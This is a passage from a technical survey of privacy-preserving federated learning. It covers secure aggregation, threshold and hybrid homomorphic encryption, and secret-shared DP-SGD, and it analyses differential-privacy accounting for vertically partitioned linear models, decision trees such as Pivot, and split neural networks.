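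The reduced noise is easiest to justify for the decision tree, where the parties add up counts and one record changes a count by at most 1. It is harder to justify for the neural network because each party takes about 100 noisy training steps before it sends anything. A record that affects an early step also changes every later gradient, and the other parties' noise is added only at the end. Clipping limits the change in each step, but over 100 steps the changes can add up to far more than that limit. The accounting for ordinary DP-SGD assumes that every step carries the full noise, so it doesn't apply here, and the network's stated ε needs a separate proof. A builder can avoid the problem by having the parties send one clipped, noisy gradient sum per step. For client-level privacy, each party can instead clip its whole update and add its noise once.

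Paillier is also slow and bulky for large models. Truex and colleagues measured 1.1 milliseconds to encrypt a parameter and 7.1 to decrypt one. Without parallel processing, a million parameters would take about 18 minutes to encrypt and two hours to decrypt. With a 2,048-bit key and one parameter per ciphertext, each party would upload 512 megabytes. Packed lattice ciphertexts, which Grivet Sébert and colleagues used for 1,000 clients, take far less space per parameter. At common security settings, a BFV ciphertext holding 8,192 values takes about 450 kilobytes, about 14 times the size of the raw values.

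### Training entirely on secret shares

In the third design, the parties secret-share their records and train the shared model together by running DP-SGD on the shares, as if a trusted server held all the data. They jointly shuffle the shared records, so nobody knows which ones are in a batch, and they reveal the parameters only after the last step. Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2022) use this design in *Private, Efficient, and Accurate* and assume that fewer than half of the parties collude.

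The awkward part is clipping. To shorten a gradient, the parties need one divided by its length, but secret sharing only makes additions and multiplications easy. Ruan and colleagues write the squared length as x · 2^k, with x between 0.5 and 1, and replace 1/√x with the polynomial

0.8277x² − 2.046x + 2.2182.

The polynomial approximation is always slightly below the true value. If the squared length is 12, then x is 0.75 and k is 4, and the polynomial gives 0.2873 for 1/√12 instead of 0.2887. With a clipping bound of 3, the clipped gradient has a length of 2.99. An approximation above the true value could leave a gradient longer than the bound, and the privacy proof would fail.

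Each of the m parties then contributes shares of Gaussian noise with variance 3σ²/(2m), so the total noise is still sufficient if a third of them add none. With three parties, enough noise also remains if one subtracts its own noise from the result.

Training a deep network this way is extremely slow. Ruan and colleagues report that the Falcon system needed more than a month and 46 terabytes of traffic to train a 16-layer image network. To reduce the joint training, they have each party run its records through a public pretrained model, and the parties jointly train only a logistic regression on the resulting features. They also start the joint training from a combination of models that each party trained locally with differential privacy. This local training uses up part of the privacy budget.

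On CIFAR-10, three parties on a fast local network reached 88% accuracy at ε = 2 in 7 minutes with one software framework and 55 minutes with another. Most of this accuracy depended on the public model. A logistic regression trained on raw pixels with the same privacy settings was more than 60 percentage points less accurate. Computing on shares lowered accuracy by less than 0.9 points compared with training on readable data.

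Ruan and colleagues also ran Kairouz and colleagues' discrete Gaussian method on the same features. Training didn't converge at ε = 2, so they used ε = 5, where the method reached 53% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The gap between the two methods is weak evidence about secret sharing, because the discrete Gaussian test split the data among 500 clients instead of three. The discrete Gaussian method also clips each client's whole update to protect everything the client holds, while Ruan and colleagues' method protects individual records.

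It is better to measure how much a party gains over training alone. With three parties and evenly spread data, joint training raised CIFAR-10 accuracy at ε = 2 from 87.2% to between 88.2% and 89.0%. With ten parties, it raised accuracy from 83.4% to 88.1%. The benefit is probably larger when the parties' records differ. In one test, averaging three local models gave 84% accuracy with evenly spread classes, but only 65% when each party held different classes.

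The protocol is therefore worth using when a few organisations each have data that is too scarce or too one-sided for averaging to work well, and a small model on public features is good enough. If three parties have plenty of similar records, a point or two of accuracy may not justify the extra work.

### Choosing a design

| | Cancelling masks | Threshold encryption | Training on shares |
|---|---|---|---|
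| Typical participants | Hundreds or thousands of phones | Organisations that stay online | About three to ten organisations |
| If a client drops out | The server rebuilds its masks | The sum needs no repair, but enough key holders must remain | Data holders can leave after sharing, but the computing parties should stay |
| Exchanges with the server | Four per round, or five with the check against a lying server | Two per round | None, but the parties exchange messages throughout every training step |
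| Keys | New keys for every round | One lasting key, divided among the parties | Only the keys for secure connections |
| Data sent | Less than twice the raw update in the published examples | About 14 times with packed BFV | Shares of all records, then constant traffic |

Masks suit phones because no one has to keep a key share safe between rounds. Five hospitals with reliable servers may prefer threshold encryption, since they can set up the key once and the aggregation server's work barely depends on which hospitals drop out.

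### Fewer messages and smaller uploads

In the original mask protocol, every client exchanges keys with every other client. *Secure Single-Server Vector Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead* reduces this to a small random set of neighbours, so the overhead per client grows only slowly with the size of the group. Clients still have to come back after sending their updates to help remove the masks.

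More recent designs give that job to a small committee. In One-Shot Private Aggregation (OPA), each client sends the server a masked update and gives the committee shares of the key to its mask. The committee adds up the shares, and the server uses the result to remove the combined mask. Ordinary clients send one message and can then disconnect.

In *DisAgg* (Mehmood, Tatsis and colleagues, 2026), clients secret-share their updates with a committee of other clients instead of masking them. The committee members add the shares they receive and return the totals. To send less data, clients pack several parameters into each polynomial. Suppose the committee has 30 members, any 20 of them can reconstruct the sum, and any 10 together learn nothing. Each polynomial then holds ten parameters and ten random numbers, so a share is a tenth of the model's size. A client uploads 30 shares, which total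 three times the model's size.

Mehmood and colleagues report that DisAgg is 4.6 times as fast as OPA for 100,000 clients on 5G connections and a model with 100,000 parameters. For a million clients and a million parameters, they predict a 25-fold speedup, using a timing model rather than a full run. DisAgg shifts work to the committee, though. In the example above, each member would download about 4 gigabytes of shares from 100,000 clients, which is a lot for a phone. DisAgg also assumes an honest-but-curious server. The server picks the committee, so a dishonest server could fill it with accomplices.

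*One-Shot Secure Aggregation* (Emmaka and Tran, 2025) combines masks with a version of CKKS in which each client has its own key. Each client sends one message per round, and the size of that message doesn't depend on the number of participants.

Hybrid homomorphic encryption reduces the upload instead. The client encrypts its update with a fast ordinary cipher, which barely increases its size, and sends the cipher's key under homomorphic encryption. The server then removes the ordinary cipher inside the homomorphic scheme, leaving the update encrypted only homomorphically. *Federated Learning* (2025) describes a 12-client system of this kind whose uploads were more than 2,000 times smaller than with BFV alone. The BFV baseline probably left most of each ciphertext unused, since packed ciphertexts are only tens of times larger than the data. The hybrid system's accuracy on handwritten digits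 was 97.6%, 1.3 percentage points below unencrypted training.

Reducing the work for clients increases the work for the server. In *A Privacy-Centric Approach*, Nguyen, Khan and colleagues (2025) trained a network of about 25,000 parameters. Encrypting an update took a client 0.008 seconds, plus half a second of preparation, but the server needed 40 seconds to convert and process each client's update. For 1,000 clients, that would be 11 hours of computing per round, although the server could spread the work over many machines.

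Key management is a bigger concern, because a trusted dealer gives every client in this system the same secret homomorphic key. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning using Hybrid Homomorphic Encryption* (2026) calls the shared key pair a critical weakness of earlier work. Threshold decryption would fix this weakness. A builder would also need to add noise, because Nguyen and colleagues decrypt the exact average.

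### What large deployments use

Google has deployed secure aggregation, as NIST notes, but not consistently for its keyboard models. In 2023, Google researchers reported that they had trained and deployed more than twenty Gboard language models with client-level differential privacy, only two of which also used secure aggregation. The server generated the noise, so the privacy guarantee holds against people who see the models, but not against a server operator who misuses what the server receives.

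One reason to add noise centrally is that phones come online unpredictably. Google used a training method that correlates the noise across rounds and doesn't depend on choosing clients at random. A single server can correlate noise this way much more easily than a changing set of phones can.

In 2025 Google also described using secure enclaves to find new words that Gboard users type. An enclave is a protected area of a processor that can compute on data without showing it to the machine's owner. Enclaves avoid most of the cryptographic overhead, but users have to trust the processor's manufacturer, and a flaw in the chip can break the protection.

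### Encrypting some contributions and adding noise to others

Some recent systems apply different protections to different clients instead of layering them on every client. In *A Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Method for Heterogeneous Clients* (Negoya, Cui and colleagues, 2025), powerful clients only encrypt their gradients, while weaker ones only clip theirs and add noise. The server sums the encrypted gradients, decrypts the result, and combines it with the noisy gradients.

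The test used 68 breast tissue samples from 23 patients, and the model predicted the activity of 250 genes from images. When at least half of the clients used encryption, the error was close to that of a fully encrypted system. With few clients, it was also clearly lower than with noise alone. Training time was between those of the fully encrypted and noise-only systems.

Encryption and differential privacy protect against different observers, so the mixture isn't necessarily private just because each method is private individually, as Negoya and colleagues argue. In their design the server decrypts the gradients, so it could read every encrypted one. Even if it decrypts only the sum, that sum contains no noise. If 20% of five clients encrypt, the sum is a single client's exact gradient.

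A separate key holder wouldn't fix this if someone still decrypts the encrypted group's sum separately. The system would have to combine all the contributions before decrypting anything. The other clients' noise could then protect an update that has no noise of its own, provided the client sending it clips it. In the current design, the encrypting clients don't clip their updates, so no finite ε applies to them.

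Even after these repairs, each client's privacy depends on the clients that add the noise. Suppose 100 clients clip their updates to length 1, and 50 of them supply all the noise, with a total variance of 1. Against an outsider, ε is about 4.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵ for one round. If the 50 clients that supply noise collude, they can subtract all of it, and the other 50 lose all differential privacy against them. If all 100 clients had supplied equal portions, 50 colluders could remove only half the variance, and ε would be about 6.6. The total noise, and so the accuracy, is the same in both cases. Drawing noise takes little computation, so there is little reason to excuse the clients that encrypt from adding it. Weak devices can use masks or hybrid encryption instead of leaving their updates unencrypted.

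In *A Selective Homomorphic Encryption Approach for Faster Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, Korkmaz and Rao (2025) encrypt a fixed percentage of each client's parameters, such as 10%. They add noise to the rest and scramble the bits of those parameters with a key that the server also holds. This cut training time on kidney scans from 861 to 399 minutes with ten clients and a large image network.

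Their privacy proof treats the encrypted parameters as adding nothing to ε and sums ε only over the others. That is correct for an eavesdropper who never gets the decryption key, but the clients decrypt the averages after every round, and those averages contain no noise. For anyone who sees them, including users of the finished model, the encrypted 10% has no differential privacy, so neither does the model as a whole. For the noisy 90%, adding up a separate ε for each of several million parameters gives an enormous total unless the noise is overwhelming.

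Korkmaz and Rao also tried to reconstruct training images from the protected updates. The reconstructions were 58% similar to the originals with 10% of the parameters encrypted and about 52% similar with 20%. Full encryption gave nearly the same result, so a score in the fifties is roughly what an attacker gets from an unreadable update. This is some evidence that partial encryption stopped this attack on updates in transit. The test didn't cover membership inference on the decrypted model, where the missing noise matters most.

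## Building the protocol when parties hold different columns: linear models and decision trees

When parties hold different columns, no party can compute the model's error by itself, even for one customer. In the fraud example, Bank A has the payments and fraud labels, and the credit agency has the credit scores. A prediction needs both payments and credit scores, so the two parties must exchange something about every record at every training step. Before training, they have to find out which rows belong to the same people.

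### Matching the records

If the parties compared plain customer lists, each would see everyone the other serves. Hashing the identifiers first barely helps, because anyone can hash every possible phone number and look for matches. Private set intersection avoids this. In a common version, each party turns its identifiers into numbers, raises them to a secret power and sends the results to the other party, which raises them to its own secret power.

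Suppose a customer's number is 3, the bank's power is 3, the agency's is 5, and they calculate modulo 23. The bank sends 3³, which is 4, and the agency raises that to the fifth power and gets 12. The agency sends 3⁵, which is 13, and the bank cubes it and gets 12 too, so the customer numbers match. With numbers of realistic size, neither party can undo the other's power.

*A Survey of Privacy Threats and Defense in Vertical Federated Learning* (Yu, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes the technique as hiding only identifiers that are not on both lists. Each party still learns which of its customers the other also has. For example, before any training begins, a bank that matches its records with those of a debt-counselling charity learns which of its customers have asked for help. A dishonest party could also add names to its list to check whether the other has them.

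Differential privacy noise does not prevent this leak. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit points out that adding noise before matching would stop the records from lining up, since customer 1042 might become 1039. The noise can be added only after matching, when the parties already know who is in the training data, so Ranbaduge and Ding (2022), in *Differentially Private Vertical Federated Learning*, call membership inference between participants meaningless. A guarantee between the parties can hide a record's contents but not its presence, so it should define neighbouring datasets by replacing a record. The noise can also hide a record's presence from outsiders who never see the matched list.

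The protocol can also hide the matched list, but this takes more computation. It attaches an encrypted 1 to each true match and an encrypted 0 to every other row, and training runs over all the rows.

### Logistic regression with two parties

Logistic regression multiplies each column by a weight, adds up the results to get a score z, and turns the score into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Because the score is a sum, each party can compute the part that comes from its own columns. The residual r is the probability minus the label, and the gradient for a column's weight is the average of r times that column.

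In this example of one step with two customers, the columns are scaled from −1 to 1, and the current weights are 1 for payments and 0.5 for credit scores.

| | Customer 1 | Customer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Payments (bank) | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Credit score (agency) | 0.8 | −0.5 |
| Fraud label (bank) | 1 | 0 |
| Bank's partial score | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Agency's partial score | 0.4 | −0.25 |
| Probability of fraud | 0.71 | 0.68 |
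| Residual | −0.29 | 0.68 |

The gradient is 0.27 for payments and −0.29 for credit scores. With a step size of 1, the weights become 0.73 and 0.79.

*Vertical Federated Learning* (Khan, ten Thij and Wilbik, 2022) describes an unprotected version in which the agency sends its partial scores to the bank and the bank returns the residuals. Both messages reveal private data. The agency has only one column, so its partial scores are the credit scores times a constant, and the bank can rank its customers by them. The residual is negative exactly when the label is 1, so the agency can read every fraud label from the signs. Each value in these messages belongs to a known person, whereas updates from parties with different records, as Yu and colleagues note, blend many samples.

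*Private federated learning on vertically partitioned data* (2017) describes training under additively homomorphic encryption, with a third party that creates the keys. Additive encryption can't compute the probability, so systems of this kind usually replace it with the straight line 1/2 + z/4. This works well near zero (0.725 instead of 0.711 for a score of 0.9) but badly for large scores, since a score of 4 gives a "probability" of 1.5. With noise included, a training step could run as follows:

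1. The bank computes 1/2 + z/4 − y for each record, using its partial score as z and the label as y. It encrypts the results and sends them to the agency.
2. The agency adds a quarter of its own partial scores under encryption. This gives the encrypted residuals, which both parties keep.
3. Each party multiplies the encrypted residuals by its own columns and adds up the results to get its encrypted gradient. It adds a random mask and passes the ciphertext to the other party.
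4. The other party adds encrypted privacy noise and sends the result to the key holder, who decrypts it.
5. Each party receives its own gradient, removes the mask and updates its weights.

| Value | Who could see it | What it would reveal | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency's partial scores | Bank | The agency's columns, combined, for each customer | Encryption |
| Residuals | Agency | Every label | Encryption |
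| Gradient for the bank's columns | Bank | Sums involving the agency's partial scores | Noise from the agency |
| Gradient for the agency's columns | Agency | Sums involving the labels | Noise from the bank |
| Gradients sent for decryption | Key holder | The same sums | Random masks |
| Final weights | Anyone with the model | Facts about the training records | Noise from both |

The gradients need noise even though they are sums. If the agency has 20 columns and a batch contains 20 records, its exact gradient gives it 20 equations for 20 residuals, which it can usually solve to recover the labels.

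To set the noise, the parties need a limit on each record's gradient. Neither party sees the whole gradient, so neither can clip it, but each can scale down its part of every record to a length of at most 0.71 and its part of the weight vector to at most 1.41. The whole record then has a length of at most 1 and the whole weight vector at most 2, which keeps the approximate residual between −1 and 1. Replacing one record therefore changes the gradient sum by at most 2. Because the parties know which records are in each batch, they can't rely on the extra privacy that random sampling normally adds.

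If each party keeps its weights to itself, the noise the other adds to its gradients is enough to protect the two parties from each other. If they exchange the final weights, the bank can subtract the noise it added to the agency's gradients, so both parties must add the full amount of noise to both gradients. Threshold decryption can replace the outside key holder, who could otherwise collude with either party to decrypt everything.

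### Noise instead of encryption

HDP-VFL, described in *Hybrid Differentially Private Federated Learning on Vertically Partitioned Data* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2020), replaces encryption with noise added to the messages. The agency adds Gaussian noise to its partial scores, and the bank adds it to the residuals. The system needs no key holder or straight-line approximation. However, each party still receives a separate value for every record, so the noise has to protect each value individually.

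For the partial scores over the whole training run, the sensitivity is

Δ = √(4k²e + 8kLe²η/b + 4L²e²Tη²/b)

where k is the maximum length of a party's weight vector, e the number of passes through the data, b the batch size, η the step size, T the number of steps and L the steepest slope of the loss. The first term covers the replaced record's own score, which can change by up to 2k in every pass. The other terms cover everyone else's scores, which change slightly because the replaced record shifts the weights.

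In the main test, k was 1 and e was 10, so the first term alone makes Δ at least 6.3. At ε = 1 and the paper's δ of 0.01, the noise has a standard deviation of at least 20, while the scores lie between −1 and 1. The bank's predictions during training become little better than random guesses, although it can still learn from its own columns and exact labels. The δ is also weak, because on a dataset of 30,000 credit-card customers it would allow about 300 exposed records in the worst case.

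Wang and colleagues tested the system on that dataset, on 569 breast tumours and on 32,561 census records. Accuracy was comparable to that of training without noise when ε was around 10, and about half as high when ε was below 0.1. On the tumour data at ε = 1, accuracy fell from 0.9 to about 0.6 when the number of passes rose from 5 to 15. The model the label holder trained alone was also comparable to the best results, so the tests don't show that the other party's noisy columns helped. The encrypted version took only two to three times as long as the unencrypted one.

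The proof also assumes that a record's residual is never larger than 1, but the party without labels trains on noisy residuals, which are usually much larger. One record can therefore move that party's weights further than the formula allows. The party could fix this by clipping the noisy residuals to between −1 and 1, which is post-processing.

In *Differentially Private Vertical Federated Learning Primitives*, Cohen-Addad, Kacham and colleagues also make the messages themselves differentially private, for simpler tasks including linear regression, clustering and counting patterns.

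### Noise on the objective or the final weights

Xu, Yuan and Wu (2019), in *Achieving Differential Privacy in Vertically Partitioned Multiparty Learning*, add noise only once, to the function that training minimises. For linear regression, the total squared error is

Σ(y − x·w)² = Σy² − 2 Σₐ (Σ y·xₐ) wₐ + Σₐ,ᵦ (Σ xₐ·xᵦ) wₐwᵦ

where a and b run over the columns, and the sums without a subscript run over the records. The data enters only through sums of products. The bank can compute the sum of payments times labels alone, while payments times credit scores takes both parties and an encryption scheme that allows one multiplication. The parties add Laplace noise to all these sums and send them to a server, which finds the best weights. However many steps that takes, it is post-processing.

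If every value lies between −1 and 1, replacing a record changes each product by at most 2. Adding up the terms for d columns gives

Δ = 2(1 + 2d + d²).

With 14 columns, Δ is 450. Xu and colleagues used a US census dataset with about 296,000 training records, so at ε = 0.1 the noise has a scale of 4,500, while the sums can reach 296,000. The method suits large datasets with few columns, because the noise grows with the square of the number of columns.

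For logistic regression, they replace the loss with a quadratic approximation, which lowers Δ to d²/4 + d but also distorts the model. They compared the method with noise on every gradient in central training:

| Dataset and method | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 10 | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, noise on the objective | 64.1% | 73.2% | 81.3% | 83.7% |
| Adult, noise on gradients | 60.0% | 69.6% | 80.2% | 83.7% |
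| Dutch, noise on the objective | 57.8% | 71.7% | 81.1% | 83.0% |
| Dutch, noise on gradients | 50.6% | 68.7% | 80.0% | 83.0% |

Adding noise to the objective worked better throughout, but the gradient method used Laplace noise, which wastes much of the privacy budget over many steps. About 75% of the people in the Adult census data belong to the larger class, so an accuracy of 73.2% is worse than always predicting that class.

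The linear regression results look much better but are hard to trust. One test used 800 columns and 64,000 training records. At ε = 1, the formula requires noise with a scale of 1.28 million on sums that can't exceed 64,000, yet the reported error was almost the same as without noise. The experiment probably used less noise than that. In nearly every linear test, the standard deviation over ten runs was also about three times the mean. Errors can't be negative, so a single run in each of these tests must have produced nearly all of the total error.

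The protocol also leaks data because pairs of parties decrypt the exact sums of products before adding noise. Suppose the agency has a column that is 1 for the only customer who went bankrupt and 0 for everyone else. Multiplying this column by the labels and summing the products gives that customer's exact label. Each party should add its noise while the sums are still encrypted.

The last option is to add noise to the final weights. The bound 2G/(nλ) for convex models applies unchanged, because it doesn't depend on who holds which column. With 30,000 records, λ = 0.001, G = 1 and the same ε and δ as in HDP-VFL, each weight needs noise of about 0.21. For a record of length at most 1, the noise in the score is also at most 0.21, compared with at least 20 in HDP-VFL.

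The drawback is that everything must stay hidden until training has reached the minimum. Wu, Cai and colleagues (2020) outline how to do this in *Privacy Preserving Vertical Federated Learning for Tree-based Models*. The weights stay encrypted, and the parties convert their partial scores into secret shares and compute the logistic function on those shares. The framework by Jin and colleagues instead assigns the secure computation to several servers and offers three protocols for different deployments.

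### Integer noise for products of columns

Secret shares hold integers, so Skellam noise is a natural fit here too. Bao, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Communication Efficient and Differentially Private Logistic Regression under the Distributed Setting*, use it for data split by records: clients add it to their trained models and take part in one secure aggregation at the very end. With data split by columns, the parties need sums of products, which changes the arithmetic:

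1. Each party multiplies its values by a scale, such as 1,000, and rounds them at random. A payment of 0.37 becomes 370 and a credit score of 0.81 becomes 810.
2. The parties multiply and add on secret shares. This customer contributes 299,700.
3. Each party adds its portion of Skellam noise to its share of the sum, and they open only the noisy total.
4. They divide by 1,000², because each product carries the scale twice. The customer's contribution becomes 0.2997.

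The squared scale requires a larger modulus. With 30,000 records, the sum of products can reach 30 billion, positive or negative, and needs 36 bits, while a sum of single values would need 26. Rounding has little effect on the privacy guarantee. With 25 columns, rounding can lengthen a record from 1,000 steps to at most 1,005, which raises the limit on the products by about 1%.

Skellam noise can be much smaller than the Laplace noise that Xu and colleagues use, because it depends mainly on the Euclidean length of the change. For 14 columns and a label, replacing a record changes the table of products by a Euclidean length of at most 21, compared with Δ = 450 for the Laplace noise. At ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the standard deviation is about 205 instead of 1,270, although the Laplace guarantee has δ = 0. The usual correction for collusion applies, so with two parties, each must draw the full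 amount of noise.

*PBM-VFL* (Tran, Castiglia and colleagues, 2025) combines secure computation with the Poisson binomial mechanism, in which a party replaces its value with the number of heads from tossing a set of biased coins. The output is already a random integer, so the parties don't need to add separate noise. The paper analyses the protection of single features as well as whole records.

### Training decision trees with Pivot

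Training a decision tree requires counting records rather than computing gradients. To choose a split, the parties must know how many records of each class would go to each side, but one party holds the labels and another may hold the column that decides the split. Pivot, Wu and colleagues' system, uses threshold Paillier encryption to count the records and secret sharing to compare candidate splits. Every client must take part in decryption, and one honest client's data stays hidden even if all the others collude.

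Suppose the clients want to split a group that contains customers 1, 2, 3 and 5 of five:

1. They hold an encrypted list that marks who is in the group: (1, 1, 1, 0, 1).
2. The label holder multiplies it by the fraud labels (1, 0, 1, 1, 0) and sends everyone the result, an encrypted (1, 0, 1, 0, 0).
3. Each client tries out splits on its own columns. The credit agency tests "score below 600", which is true for customers 1, 3 and 4. It adds up their entries in both lists and gets an encrypted count of two customers, both fraudulent.
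4. The clients turn the counts into secret shares. To share the count of 2, one client adds an encrypted 30 and another an encrypted 50, and together they decrypt 82. One keeps 82 − 30 = 52 as its share, and the other keeps −50.
5. Using the shares, they compute how well each split separates the classes and reveal only the best one.
6. The client that owns the winning column updates the encrypted list for each branch.

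Step 5 uses Gini impurity, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared class fractions. The group is half fraudulent, so its impurity is 0.5. After the split, each branch contains a single class and has an impurity of 0, so the gain is 0.5.

The counting in step 3 requires no communication and takes a small part of the training time. Most of the time goes into step 4, where the clients decrypt the counts together. In the default test, three clients with 15 columns each considered eight possible splits per column and four classes. Choosing each split in the tree took 3,600 joint decryptions, regardless of the number of records. With 200,000 records, training took about 35 minutes, compared with less than a minute without any protection. It was up to 37.5 times faster than a version that used only secret sharing. Each extra level of the tree roughly doubles the time, and a random forest repeats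 the process for every tree.

These timings exclude the time needed to prepare multiplication triples. They were also measured with 1,024-bit Paillier keys. The usual minimum is now 2,048 bits, which makes each operation several times slower. *Tree-based Models for Vertical Federated Learning* (2025) lists newer encrypted systems, including PrivDT for two parties and SiGBDT, which trains boosted trees with function secret sharing. In function secret sharing, the parties hold shares of a function, such as a comparison, and not only shares of numbers.

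Encryption hardly affected Pivot's accuracy. A single Pivot tree classified 88.61% of bank-marketing records correctly, compared with 88.62% for an ordinary tree, and both scored 82.15% on credit-card data. None of these trees contained privacy noise.

### Adding noise to the released tree

The exact tree can reveal training data to the parties that built it. If colluding clients own every column on a path, they know which of the matched records end up in its leaf, and the leaf's label probably reveals those people's labels. Pivot's enhanced version hides the thresholds and leaf labels, but training on 200,000 records takes about 12 hours because every split requires a joint decryption for each record. The clients must also cooperate on every prediction.

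To release a readable tree, Wu and colleagues propose differential privacy noise at three points, all computed on secret shares:

- **Stopping:** the clients add Laplace noise of scale 1/ε to the number of records before deciding whether to split further.
- **Choosing a split:** they pick a split at random, with probability proportional to e^(ε·gain/4), so better splits are more likely. This is called the exponential mechanism.
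- **Labelling a leaf:** they add Laplace noise to the class counts and choose the largest.

A tree of depth h has a total privacy loss of 2(h + 1)ε. With a total of 0.5 and a depth of four, each step gets an ε of 0.05. In Truex and colleagues' system for data split by records, each count used to compare attributes got only about 0.003 under the same total and depth. That system decrypts a noisy count for every attribute, while Pivot keeps the counts hidden, so only the choice adds to the privacy loss.

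Wu and colleagues report no experiments with this noise, and a builder would need to change the formula for choosing a split so that it multiplies the gain by the number of records in the group. The 4 in the exponent comes from a sensitivity of 2, which applies to that product, but Pivot uses the gain alone, which is a fraction below 1. At ε = 0.05, a split with a gain of 0.05 would be only 0.06% more likely to be chosen than a useless one, so the tree would be almost random. With 10,000 records, the multiplied gain is 500, and the good split is about 500 times as likely to be chosen as the useless one.

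The clients should also fix the possible thresholds without looking at the data, for example by spacing them evenly. If a client takes them from its own records, the released tree may contain someone's exact income, no matter how random the choice between splits was.

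## Building the protocol when parties hold different columns: neural networks

Neural networks can pick up patterns that linear models miss. When parties hold different columns, they usually divide the network between them. Each party's local network turns its columns of each record into a list of numbers called an embedding. A shared top model then makes the prediction from all the parties' embeddings.

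Training all of this on secret shares would be extremely slow, as the Falcon system showed, so Jin and colleagues at Visa Research hide only the top model. In their experiments, two clients hold different parts of each image, and each runs an 18-layer network on its own part, while the top model has a single layer.

### Hiding only the top model

The clients run their local networks on readable data, while three servers train the top model on secret shares. Each shared number has three pieces, and each server holds two of them. One server alone learns nothing, but any two can reconstruct everything, so the protocol assumes that at most one server is corrupt. It also assumes that all servers and clients are honest-but-curious. With fixed local networks, training runs as follows:

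1. Each client computes the embeddings of all its records and secret-shares them with the servers. The client with the labels shares those too. This happens only once, because a fixed network always gives the same embedding for the same record.
2. In each step, the servers take a batch of B records and compute, on shares, the top model's gradient g_j for each record j.
3. They clip each gradient to a maximum length γ:

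   ḡ_j = g_j / max(1, ‖g_j‖/γ).

4. They add up the clipped gradients, add noise z that they sampled jointly before training, and divide by the batch size:

   g̃ = (1/B) · (Σ ḡ_j + z), where each coordinate of z has standard deviation σγ.

5. They use g̃ to update their shares of the top model. After the last step, they reveal the model.

In the main experiments, B is 128 and γ is 1.2. The procedure is ordinary DP-SGD, with the three servers replacing a trusted one.

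The guarantee fails if a client has trained its local network on the same private records. Removing one customer would then change the network and therefore every other customer's embedding, and clipping doesn't limit that effect. Jin and colleagues avoid the problem by using networks trained on public images.

Their proof also covers only the removal of one record's gradient. Parties with matched records need a guarantee that covers replacing a record, and a replacement can change the sum by 2γ instead of γ. Without random sampling, noise set to give ε = 1 for removal gives an ε of about 2.2 for replacement.

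### Why matched records need more noise

DP-SGD usually gets much of its privacy from random sampling. With 50,000 records and batches of 128, each record has a 0.26% chance of being in any given batch. An observer who doesn't know which batches used a record learns little about it from any one noisy gradient.

Parties with matched records lose this benefit. Row 17 is the same customer in every client's table, so if the servers request the embeddings of rows 17, 204 and 3,951, every client knows who is in the batch. Choosing the rows at random doesn't help, because the clients still have to know which rows' embeddings to send.

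Known batches require much more noise than random, secret ones. Suppose training makes 20 passes through the data (epochs), so each record contributes 20 times. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the exact Gaussian formula requires a noise multiplier of 3.7 for one contribution in a known batch, and √20 times as much, or 16.7, for 20 contributions. If the batches are random and secret, a multiplier between 1 and 1.5 is enough.

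### Shuffling the records in secret

If the local networks are fixed, the servers hold every embedding before training starts, so they can choose the batches without telling the clients. At the start of each epoch, they shuffle the shared rows. Each pair of servers takes a turn rearranging the rows in an order that the third doesn't know and refreshing the shares. Every server misses one of the three rearrangements, so none knows the final order. The servers then split the shuffled rows into about 391 batches.

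The shuffle hides who is in each batch, but the stated ε is too low. Jin and colleagues calculate it as if every batch were a fresh, independent random sample (Poisson sampling), whereas a shuffle uses each record exactly once per epoch. *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods for one epoch of 10,000 batches with δ = 10⁻⁶. At a noise multiplier of 0.5, ε was below 1.96 with Poisson sampling and above 10.99 with shuffling. At a multiplier of 1.3, it was below 0.031 with Poisson sampling and above 0.26 with shuffling.

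According to *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024), leading implementations of DP-SGD often make the mistake of shuffling their data but reporting the ε for Poisson sampling. *Scalable DP-SGD* (2024) finds that the privacy gap between shuffling and Poisson sampling persists over many epochs, even when the data is reshuffled for each one.

For the secret-shuffle protocol at a stated ε of 1, the bound on ε is between 16 and 29 without counting any privacy gain from shuffling. The true value is probably well below that, especially since the servers reveal only the final model, but nobody has proved how far below.

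The accounting would be sound with a small change to the protocol: random allocation, which puts each record into one randomly chosen batch per epoch, independently of the other records. The batches would vary in size, so the servers would have to pad them with blank records to hide the sizes. Che and Xu (2026), in *Privacy Amplification Without Independence*, note that exact accounting exists for this scheme, while tight accounting for shuffling is still an open problem. They also show that a builder can reuse software based on formulas for Poisson sampling, which remain valid for the removal of a record if they use Rényi divergence at whole-number orders of 2 or more. Accountants that track the full distribution of privacy loss need new calculations, and *Fast Privacy Loss Accounting for Random Allocation via Multiscale FFT* (2026) addresses how to do them more efficiently.

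### Correlated noise

Jin and colleagues' other protocol lets everyone know the batches and instead correlates the noise across training steps. The model at any point depends on the sum of all the gradients so far, so independent noise would keep building up. Correlated noise is chosen so that later steps cancel part of what earlier steps added. According to *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (2025), companies already use such methods on a global scale.

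The version here comes from Kalinin and Lampert (2024), in *Banded Square Root Matrix Factorization for Differentially Private Model Training*. Let the rows of a matrix X be the gradient sums from successive steps. Apart from the step size, the parameters after each step are then AX, where A has ones on and below the diagonal. The method splits A into a product BC and computes

B(CX + Z) = A(X + C⁻¹Z)

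where Z is independent Gaussian noise. The noise only has to protect CX, because multiplying by B afterwards is post-processing. The right-hand side shows how to run it in practice: train as usual, but add the rows of C⁻¹Z to the gradients. If C is the identity matrix, this is ordinary DP-SGD.

Kalinin and Lampert use the square root of A for C. Its first column is 1, 1/2, 3/8, 5/16 and so on, and the first column of its inverse is 1, −1/2, −1/8, −1/16 and so on. If the servers draw z₁, z₂ and z₃, they add the following noise:

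| Step | Noise added | Total noise so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | z₁ | z₁ |
| 2 | z₂ − z₁/2 | z₂ + z₁/2 |
| 3 | z₃ − z₂/2 − z₁/8 | z₃ + z₂/2 + 3z₁/8 |

Independent noise would have accumulated to z₁ + z₂ + z₃. The tradeoff is that each noise draw has to be larger, because one record's gradient now affects several rows of CX.

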